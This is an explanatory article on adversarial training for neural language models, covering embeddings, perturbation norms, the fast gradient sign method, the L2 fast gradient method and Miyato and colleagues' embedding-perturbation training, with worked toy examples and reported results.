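# Adversarial training for neural language models: from the fast gradient sign method to Madry et al.'s min-max objective

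## Text models, embeddings and worst-case inputs

At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training inputs to increase a neural network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the alteration, and the network then learns from the altered inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method practical for image classifiers. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its usual mathematical form, as a minimisation of the worst loss that the alterations can cause. For language models, the algorithm usually alters the embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that represent words, because words themselves cannot be changed by small amounts.

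Some researchers also use "adversarial training" to describe generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, reviews both uses in language processing and warns against confusing them.

### From a sentence to a loss

A text model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's number in that vocabulary. In teaching slides from UNC Charlotte, "dessert was great" becomes the numbers 3, 9824 and 226. These numbers are only labels, so their size has no useful meaning. A one-hot vector represents a label in a form that a network can multiply. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else.

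One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning. The vectors for cat, dog and book are all equally different from one another, as Çöltekin (2026) points out in lecture slides from the University of Tübingen. Language models address this with an embedding matrix, which holds one embedding for each token. Multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector selects that token's embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings together with the rest of the network, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings. Current language models still use this method, and a 2026 textbook draft from Stanford University describes embeddings as their basic unit for representing meaning.

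In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write Z for the one-hot vectors of a sentence, V for the embedding matrix, X = VZ for the resulting embeddings, and f_θ(X) for the network's output. θ stands for all the weights that training can adjust, including those in V.

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of four tokens, each with a two-number embedding: awful (−0.8, 0.3), film (0.1, 0.4), great (0.9, 0.2) and plot (0.2, 0.5). To score a review for the class "positive", the network adds up the embeddings of its tokens, doubles the first number of the sum and subtracts the second. The review "great film" sums to (1.0, 0.6) and scores 2 × 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. "Awful film" scores −2.1.

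The softmax function turns scores into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each class's score and dividing each result by the sum over all classes. If "great film" scores 1.4 for the class "positive", and the class "negative" always scores 0, the probability that it is positive is e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + 1), or 0.80. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, here −ln 0.80 = 0.22. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. A generative language model uses the same calculation, with every token in the vocabulary as a class and the actual next token as the correct one.

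Pre-training sets the weights by training the network to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as sorting reviews. Zhu and colleagues perturb the embeddings during fine-tuning.

### Two gradients of the same loss

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a chosen set changes, and its use depends on which set is chosen. For "great film", the gradient with respect to the two weights (2, −1) is about (−0.20, −0.12), so raising either weight a little would lower the loss. Ordinary training makes small changes of this kind over many examples until the weights fit the data.

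The gradient with respect to the input measures how the loss changes as the embeddings move while the weights stay fixed. In the toy network it is about (−0.40, 0.20) for each of the two tokens, so lowering the first number of each embedding and raising the second increases the loss on this review. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) describes training as a search over θ for a low loss, and an attack as a search over the input for a high loss with θ fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the network's layers and efficiently gives the gradients for both searches.

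Training and perturbation can both change embeddings, and the two are often confused. When training changes the embedding of "great" in the matrix V, the change affects every later sentence containing that word. A perturbation, written r or δ, is a vector that the algorithm adds to the embeddings of one example for one calculation and then discards. It is adversarial if the algorithm chose it to raise the loss.

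### How large is a perturbation?

An attacker who can change an input without limit can always make the model fail, so the adversary gets a budget, ε, which is the maximum size of the perturbation. Size is usually measured with a norm. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

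The perturbations within a given budget form a ball, though under some norms the ball is not round. With ε = 1 in two dimensions, the L∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The L2 ball is a disc of radius 1 that touches the middle of each side of that square but excludes the corners.

| Perturbation | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Inside the square? | Inside the disc? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
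| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1 | yes | yes |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.13 | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | yes | no |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | no | no |

The corners of a square are 41% farther from its centre than the middles of its sides. In a d-dimensional cube, the corners are √d times as far from the centre as the middles of the faces. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained a classifier on film reviews averaging 239 tokens, each embedded as 256 numbers. An average review therefore has 61,184 dimensions, which makes the ratio about 247. A value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

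The embeddings of a sentence with several tokens form a matrix. The matrix counterpart of the L2 norm is the Frobenius norm, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perturbation of (0.3, 0) on one token and (0, 0.4) on the next has a Frobenius norm of 0.5. The limit on the norm applies to the sentence as a whole, so the adversary may concentrate the perturbation on one token or spread it over all of them.

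Balls are a convenient choice for the adversary's allowed set S, but S can have other shapes. For images, Mądry and colleagues also mention small rotations and shifts.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a faint pattern, scaled by 0.005, is added, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Attacks on simpler classifiers are older; the tutorial cites work from 2004. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found them in deep networks for images.

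The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Suppose an adversary can change the embeddings of "great film" by a Frobenius norm of at most 0.5. Adding (−0.316, 0.158) to each of the two embeddings reaches that limit and lowers the score from 1.4 to −0.18. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 to 0.45, so the toy classifier misclassifies the review. Adding (0.158, 0.316) to each embedding has the same Frobenius norm but leaves the score unchanged, because the effects of the two coordinates cancel. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a harmless one. Szegedy and colleagues saw this contrast on handwritten digits. Their networks misclassified every adversarial digit, although the changes were hard to see, but still classified 51% of digits correctly under heavy random noise.

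To find such inputs, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the image nearest to the original, by L2 distance, to which the network would give some chosen wrong label. That problem is hard to solve directly. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it, they solved an easier one instead:

minimise c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

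Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and the loss is computed for the wrong label, so a low loss means that the network assigns that label a high probability. The constant c controls how strongly the objective penalises distance from the original. With a large c, the altered image stays close to the original but the network may not misclassify it. With a small c, the network misclassifies the image, but the alteration is larger. The L-BFGS optimisation routine, which uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves, solved the problem for one value of c, and an outer search then looked for the c that gave the adversarial image closest to the original.

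L-BFGS gave good results but required a lot of computation. If it took 20 steps for each value of c and the search tried 10 values, one image would need 200 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Adversarial examples also go out of date, because every weight update changes the network they fooled. Szegedy and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which helped somewhat. But nobody showed at the time that this could beat dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and takes little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues partly attributed this to the amount of computation L-BFGS needed, which made extensive experiments difficult.

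Such inputs are less surprising given what ordinary training optimises. It minimises the average loss over examples drawn from the data, and Mądry and colleagues point out that this goal doesn't take an adversary into account. A network can do very well on average even if almost every input it handles correctly is very close to one it gets wrong.

### Why the perturbation moved to the embeddings

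Changing a pixel from 0.500 to 0.501 still gives a valid image, but changing a one-hot vector from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.01, 0.99, 0) gives a vector that represents no token. The smallest change that produces another text is swapping one token for another. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) represents this swap as a vector with −1 at the old token's position and +1 at the new one's. For any two tokens, this vector has an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √2, or about 1.41. An L2 ball of radius 1.4 around a one-hot sentence therefore contains no other sentence, while a ball of radius 1.42 contains every possible single-token swap, including both "great" for "awful" and "great" for "terrific".

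Swapping a word can also change the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that if "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", the classifier should change its label. Changing a single character is less likely to change the correct label. In one of their examples, turning "mood" into "mooP" changes the classifier's label for a news item from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%, though a reader would take it for a typo. In the team's test with crowd workers, median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on unaltered news items to 85.71% on altered ones.

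Perturbing the embeddings avoids the problem, because the network accepts any vector of real numbers in place of an embedding. Miyato and colleagues perturbed them for this reason. Adding a perturbation δ to the embeddings X makes the model's output f_θ(X + δ). Many models also have vectors for the position of each token, which Zhu and colleagues do not perturb.

Perturbing embeddings can produce an input that no one could type. After the attack on "great film", the embedding of "great" is at (0.584, 0.358), which matches no token in the vocabulary. It is also less clear what counts as a "small" perturbation. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues could argue that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of a pixel's range, because 8-bit pixels discard them. Embeddings have no such natural unit. Zhu and colleagues keep the norm of δ small and assume that the correct label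 does not change.

### Two aims

People train on adversarial perturbations for two reasons. One is to improve clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Here the perturbation acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. This was the only aim of Miyato and colleagues, who did not propose their method as a defence because they reasoned that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Their method cut the error on film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%.

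Zhu and colleagues also did not focus on security. They note that adversarial training had reduced the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image datasets, yet several groups had found that it improved language models. Adversarial training is still used as a regulariser. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal logic, the team perturbed embeddings with FreeLB to stabilise a text classifier. The score, 57.53, was the same as with a method that needed less computation, and the team did not use FreeLB on its larger model because of the training time.

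The other aim is to withstand an attacker. This is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after a stated attack has altered each one within a stated allowed set. High clean accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy. The news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 91.73% on unaltered texts. Their attack had access to the model's weights and used input gradients to choose which characters to change, up to a tenth of those in a text. It succeeded 98.16% of the time, which puts robust accuracy below 2%.

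Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better search can only lower it. The same team also tried a greedy search, which commits to one change at a time, and it fooled the classifier less often than the search that kept several candidate combinations. Testing with the greedy search alone would have overstated the classifier's robustness.

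## The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every number in the input by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass, so a network can train on new adversarial examples at every step.

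### Deriving the step

Let x be the input, δ the perturbation and g the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Close to x, the loss changes almost in proportion to the perturbation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ

The dot product g · δ multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. The adversary wants the largest possible sum, but an L∞ budget limits every entry of δ to between −ε and ε. Using the full ε on one entry leaves just as much for the others, so the adversary can choose each entry separately. The best choice is ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

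δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. (Under an L2 budget the entries do compete, and the best step follows the gradient itself.)

In the toy network, the gradient for each token of "great film" is about (−0.40, 0.20). With ε = 0.25, FGSM adds (−0.25, 0.25) to both embeddings. The score falls from 1.4 to −0.1, and the network misclassifies the review. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.74. The linear approximation predicts only 0.52 because it doesn't account for the loss getting steeper as the score falls.

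Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of attacks and defences, that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM also does not search for the smallest perturbation that works. It still often succeeds. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet confidently labelled it a gibbon.

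### How small changes add up

FGSM came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks were too non-linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they were too linear. Their argument started from a linear model, which multiplies its input x by a vector of weights w. A perturbation δ changes the output by w · δ, and under an L∞ limit of ε, the change is largest when δ = ε · sign(w). If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m, this perturbation shifts the output by εmn.

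MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25 and an average weight size of 0.1, the output shifts by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. No pixel changes by more than 0.25, and a person can still read the digit. Random changes of ±0.25 mostly cancel out, and if every weight has a size of 0.1, they typically shift the output by about 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7.

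Designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation designed for a linear model to fool deep networks too. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the digits altered by FGSM. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

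### Logistic regression and the L1 norm

In logistic regression, FGSM is exact: no other perturbation within the L∞ budget causes a higher loss. The model gives an input the score w · x + b, where b is a constant, and the label y is 1 or −1. The margin is y(w · x + b), which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−margin)).

The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the adversary only has to make the margin as small as possible. FGSM does this by adding −εy · sign(w) to the input, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Training on the worst-case inputs therefore means minimising

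log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

The formula in the 2014 paper misplaces the label, so the penalty has opposite effects on the two classes. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) corrects the formula.

The toy network is a logistic regression with b = 0. Its weights for the four numbers in "great film" are 2, −1, 2 and −1, so their L1 norm is 6. With ε = 0.25, the margin falls by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, from 1.4 to −0.1, as found above.

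L1 weight decay, an older way of keeping weights small, also uses this norm, but adds λ‖w‖₁, where λ is a constant, to the loss outside the logarithm. Unlike the penalty in adversarial training, its size does not depend on how well the model handles an example. The table compares the two methods for ‖w‖₁ = 10 and ε = λ = 0.25.

| Margin on the clean input | Ordinary loss | Added by FGSM | Added by weight decay |
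|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 5.01 | 2.49 | 2.5 |
| 1 (barely right) | 0.31 | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| 8 (confidently right) | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 2.5 |

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the penalty can fade once the model is confidently right. They warned that the penalty may never fade in a model too simple to fit the data, and that adversarial training then makes the fit worse. On MNIST, their maxout networks trained well with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

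Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades by itself. They trained a logistic regression model on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 to tell 3s from 7s. For much of the training, the model did not make confident, correct predictions, so the penalty acted like ordinary weight decay and drove most of the weights towards zero. The final model correctly classified about 96% of clean digits and 71% of FGSM examples. But it relied on so few pixels that setting a small number of them to 1 reduced its accuracy to chance. An ordinary model withstood that attack but failed against FGSM.

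Results on linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, suggest that the right account depends on the budget. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that when a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with any budget below a threshold gives the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. Lasso, the standard regression method with an L1 penalty, approaches that solution only as its penalty shrinks to zero. However, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) reports that with a large enough budget, the best solution sets every weight to zero.

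### Training on a mixture

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues combined the loss on each clean input with the loss on its FGSM version:

α · loss(x) + (1 − α) · loss(x + ε · sign(g))

Goodfellow et al. set α, the weight on the clean loss, to 0.5 as a first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. Training recomputes the perturbation from the current weights at every step. Each step needs two forward and backward passes, compared with one in standard training. The pass on the clean input also supplies the input gradient g, so computing the perturbation doesn't require a third.

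The first test used a maxout network that already trained with dropout. Adding FGSM examples lowered its error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images. The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, it overfitted and its error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, five runs from different random starting points averaged 0.782% error, with four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%.

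The team decided how long to train the larger network by watching its error on adversarial versions of held-out digits, because its error on clean ones had almost stopped changing. Its average error of 0.782% on clean digits was the best then reported for models that ignore the layout of the pixels, but was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method. Adversarial training thus improved clean accuracy only slightly.

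The effect on FGSM examples was much larger, and the team compared it with training on random noise of the same maximum size.

| Training inputs for the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Digits with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
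| Clean digits and FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Adding random noise to the training digits barely helped because the noise's dot product with any fixed direction is zero on average, which is also why noise barely changes a linear model's output. Many noisy digits were no harder for the network than clean ones, and some were easier, whereas FGSM finds perturbations that make the digits harder.

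The improvement also held against examples made for the original network, on which the new network's error was 19.6%. The original network's error on examples made for the new one was 40.9%. However, all of these examples came from single FGSM steps, and Mądry and colleagues later showed that attacks with several smaller steps still fool networks trained this way.

### Perturbing hidden layers

The same calculation can perturb a hidden layer, using the gradient with respect to that layer's activations (the numbers it outputs). Szegedy and colleagues had reported that perturbing hidden layers regularised a network best, but their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. In networks with unbounded units, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training made the hidden activations very large.

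Suppose a hidden unit outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by 3, giving 6. Adding a perturbation of 0.25 to the unit's output changes the result by 0.75. If training raises the output to 200 and lowers the weight to 0.03, the result is still 6, but the same perturbation now changes it by only 0.0075. The loss under attack falls even though the network still computes the same function of its input.

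When a perturbation is added to a network's hidden activations, training can make the activations larger so that the perturbation has less effect. Perturbing the input avoids this in image models, because training cannot rescale the pixels. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an experiment with rotating the hidden activations, which removes the benefit of making them larger, but this regularised the network much less than perturbing the input did. Text models have the same problem when the perturbation is added to the embeddings, because embeddings are weights that training can enlarge.

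### Is linearity the cause?

FGSM's success was Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear explanation. They also found that when a maxout network and a classifier with no hidden layers both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and a radial basis function network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. The radial basis function network is strongly non-linear and confident only near particular points, so the difference suggests that the maxout network behaves much like a linear model, though 54.3% is well above chance for nine wrong classes.

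Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) later provided mathematical support in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, which studies networks with random weights and d inputs. For an input vector of length √d, the output is typically around 1, and the gradient stays almost constant unless the input moves a distance comparable to √d. A single step along the gradient can therefore change the sign of the output, and the length of that step does not grow with d. With 10,000 inputs, the input vector has a length of 100 and the step a length of roughly 1. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for networks with more layers, but neither proof covers trained networks.

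Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the εmn argument leaves out the model's ordinary score, w · x. Adding inputs increases this score as well as the shift that an adversary can cause, so the ratio between them need not change. To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

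This objection does not apply to Bubeck and colleagues' networks, which have random weights. Random weights are unrelated to the input, so their contributions largely cancel and the output stays near 1 regardless of the number of inputs. Training aligns the weights with the data, so the output can grow with the number of inputs.

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts until it lies close to the data. The boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary, because this barely affects accuracy. In one calculation, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but lets an adversary cross the boundary easily by moving inputs in the low-variance direction. Linear models can have this weakness, but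 linearity alone does not cause it.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether networks are linear where FGSM attacks them. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each one. They computed every piece that the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses. The line crossed many pieces, whereas under the strict linear explanation both images would lie in the same one. It also crossed more pieces than a line of equal length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10 for ordinarily trained networks.

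A loss made up of many linear pieces can still be close to linear if the pieces have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the FGSM step. These differed by more than 250% on average, which is strong evidence against the claim that the loss is roughly linear over the whole step. FGSM can still succeed because it only needs the loss to be higher at the end of the step.

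Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out a related difficulty in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If the loss were linear throughout the L∞ ball, FGSM would already find its highest value there and further steps could not increase it, but in practice multi-step attacks find much more damaging inputs. Salvatore and colleagues propose as an explanation that networks confidently assign far too large a region of the input space to each class, and report that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause.

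The linear explanation is still in use: *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in a network's accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear the network is. This measure is doubtful for networks trained to be robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that DiffAI, a training method that bounds a network's outputs over whole regions of inputs, produced networks with several times fewer linear pieces than ordinary training did. These networks were harder to attack even though they were more linear.

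## The fast gradient method on word embeddings

FGSM moves every number in the input by the same amount because an L∞ budget limits each number separately. If the budget limits the L2 norm instead, the best single step is in the direction of the gradient. This step is the fast gradient method (FGM), which Miyato and colleagues used in 2016 to extend adversarial training to text.

### The best step under any norm

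As before, the adversary wants the largest g · δ, the predicted rise in the loss, but the limit of ε on the size of δ can now apply to any norm. Doubling δ doubles the predicted rise, so the best step always uses the whole budget. The rise is then ε times the largest value that g · u can take for any vector u with a norm of 1. Mathematicians call that value the dual norm of g:

highest predicted rise = ε × (dual norm of g)

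The dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm, which gives FGSM and its predicted rise of ε‖g‖₁. The L2 norm is its own dual. This follows from writing the dot product as ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. With both lengths fixed, the product is largest when the angle is zero, so δ should point the same way as g:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing g by its length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying by ε scales it to the edge of the ball. An L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, has the L∞ norm as its dual. Under an L1 budget, the adversary changes only the entry with the largest absolute gradient.

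Suppose the gradient is (4, −3, 0.1) and ε = 0.5.

| Norm that the budget limits | Best step | L2 length of the step | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (FGSM) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.866 | 3.55 |
| L2 (FGM) | (0.400, −0.300, 0.010) | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| L1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 2.00 |

FGSM gains more than FGM here only because its step is longer. Scaled to the same length of 0.866, the FGM step becomes (0.693, −0.520, 0.017), with a predicted rise of 4.33. But the first two entries of that step exceed the L∞ limit of 0.5, so the FGSM step is still the best choice within that limit.

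### What the sign discards

FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. In the example, the third entry contributes only 0.05 of the predicted rise of 3.55, but it accounts for a third of the step's squared length. FGM changes that entry by 0.01.

The choice between FGSM and FGM hardly matters in the toy network, because the gradient entries for "great film" differ in size by only a factor of two. FGSM with ε = 0.25 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 and lowers the score from 1.4 to −0.10. FGM with ε = 0.5 produces the perturbation used earlier to introduce adversarial examples, (−0.316, 0.158) on each token, and lowers the score to −0.18.

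The difference can be much larger in a long text. Suppose one token in a 239-token review accounts for almost the whole gradient, which is spread evenly over the 256 numbers in that token's embedding. FGSM would still move the other 238 tokens just as far. Its predicted rise in loss would be about 6% of what FGM achieves with a perturbation of the same L2 length.

Because FGM divides by ‖g‖₂, its perturbation has length ε however confident the model is. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a "fast gradient value" method that adds the raw gradient without rescaling it, so its perturbations shrink as the model becomes confident. For "great film", the raw gradient has length 0.63 when the probability of the correct class is 0.80, and would have length 0.003 at a probability of 0.999.

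### How the step got its names

Goodfellow and colleagues named only the sign version. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) lists the L2 step as "fast grad. L2" and credits it to an earlier paper by Takeru Miyato and co-authors. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) keeps that name. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) calls the same step the "fast gradient method (FGM)" and defines it as FGSM generalised to an L2 bound. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still uses that definition.

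Other sources use FGM as the name of the whole family. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) treats FGSM as the L∞ version of FGM, and the software library MindSpore (2019) has a single "FastGradientMethod" class that takes the norm as a setting.

The "fast grad. L∞" method in Kurakin and colleagues' list is easy to confuse with FGSM. It uses the raw gradient instead of its signs, dividing it by its largest absolute entry and multiplying by ε. For ε = 0.5, the gradient (4, −3, 0.1) gives the perturbation (0.5, −0.375, 0.0125). The predicted rise in loss is 3.13, compared with 3.55 for FGSM under the same limit.

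Kurakin and colleagues also trained image classifiers with different kinds of adversarial step. Training with the L2 step left clean accuracy on ImageNet at 76.8%, the same as without adversarial training. But the network classified only 22.5% of images correctly under a one-step sign attack with ε = 16 that pushed each image towards its least likely class. A network trained on that attack, and for longer, classified 73.9% correctly.

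The units of ε probably explain much of this. The team measured ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so the sign attack with ε = 16 changes every number in the image by 16. If the L2 step used the same values of ε, its total length was at most 16, which is a typical change of 0.03 per number when spread over the 268,203 numbers in a standard input to this network.

### One training step on text

Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state. They first pre-trained it to predict the next word. To train it as a classifier, they repeated the following step:

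```
for each batch of texts with labels:
    V_norm     = normalise(V)                  # fixed scale, see below
    s          = dropout(look up each text's tokens in V_norm)
    clean_loss = loss(s, label; θ)
    g          = gradient of clean_loss with respect to s
    r          = ε · g / ‖g‖₂                  # one norm for each text
    r          = constant(r)                   # no gradient through r
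    adv_loss   = loss(s + r, label; θ)
    update θ, including V, to lower the average of clean_loss + adv_loss
```

The vector s holds all the embeddings of one text, joined end to end, and FGM treats it as a single input. The team's formula, r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, has a minus sign because g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which falls as the loss rises.

The perturbation r depends on the weights θ because the gradient does. Miyato and colleagues compute r from a fixed copy of the current weights, so backpropagation treats it as a constant. This makes almost no difference with FGSM, because a very small change in the weights rarely flips the sign of a gradient entry, but the direction of an FGM step shifts a little with every change in the weights.

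The training loss is the sum of the clean and adversarial losses, weighted equally. For "great film" with ε = 0.5, the clean loss is 0.22 and the adversarial loss is 0.79, for a total of 1.01. The perturbed review accounts for most of this total, even though the model already classifies the clean review correctly. As with FGSM, each training step takes two forward and two backward passes.

The team applied dropout to the embeddings before computing the perturbation because that order worked best. In long reviews, they perturbed at most 400 words from each end. The method adds only one new setting, ε, which they chose for each dataset using held-out examples. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, ε = 5 worked very well.

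### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Training can enlarge the embeddings, as it can hidden activations, until a perturbation of length ε has almost no effect. Suppose training multiplies every embedding in the toy network by 10 and divides the two scoring weights by 10. "Great film" still scores 1.4. But the FGM step with ε = 0.5 now lowers the score by only 0.16, compared with 1.58 before the change, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

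Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. For each of the numbers in an embedding, they subtracted the mean over the vocabulary and divided by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts:

normalised embedding = (v − mean) / standard deviation

In the toy vocabulary, the first number in each embedding is −0.8 for awful, 0.1 for film, 0.9 for great and 0.2 for plot. If film makes up 40% of the training text and the other words 20% each, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.54. After normalisation, great becomes 1.48 and awful becomes −1.67. Multiplying all four embeddings by 10 multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 10 too, so the normalised values stay the same.

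Normalisation also makes it possible to judge roughly how large ε is. Each number in an embedding now has an average square of 1 over the training text, so an embedding of 256 numbers typically has a length of about 16, and all the embeddings of an average IMDB review together have a length of about 247. An ε of 5 is about 2% of the review's length in this sense.

Normalizing the embeddings fixes only their average scale, however. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens can sit 50 standard deviations from the mean in some dimension while contributing only a quarter of that dimension's variance. Training could therefore still move rare but informative words too far from the mean for the perturbation to have much effect.

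Normalising the embeddings slightly raised the error of models trained without perturbations, from 7.33% to 7.39% on IMDB. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (*Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, 2019) left out normalisation because it lowered accuracy in their first experiments. Adding the adversarial loss still cut their IMDB error from 6.43% to 5.96%, so the embeddings did not grow enough to cancel the benefit. These figures measure error on unperturbed text, but in a robustness test with a fixed ε, a model with larger embeddings could look more robust without classifying texts any differently.

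### One budget per text or one per token

FGM applies a single limit, ε, to the size of the perturbation across the whole text and divides the perturbation among tokens according to the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the token embeddings and g_t is the part for token t, that token's embedding moves by ε · g_t / ‖g‖₂. Tokens with a strong influence on the loss therefore receive most of the perturbation.

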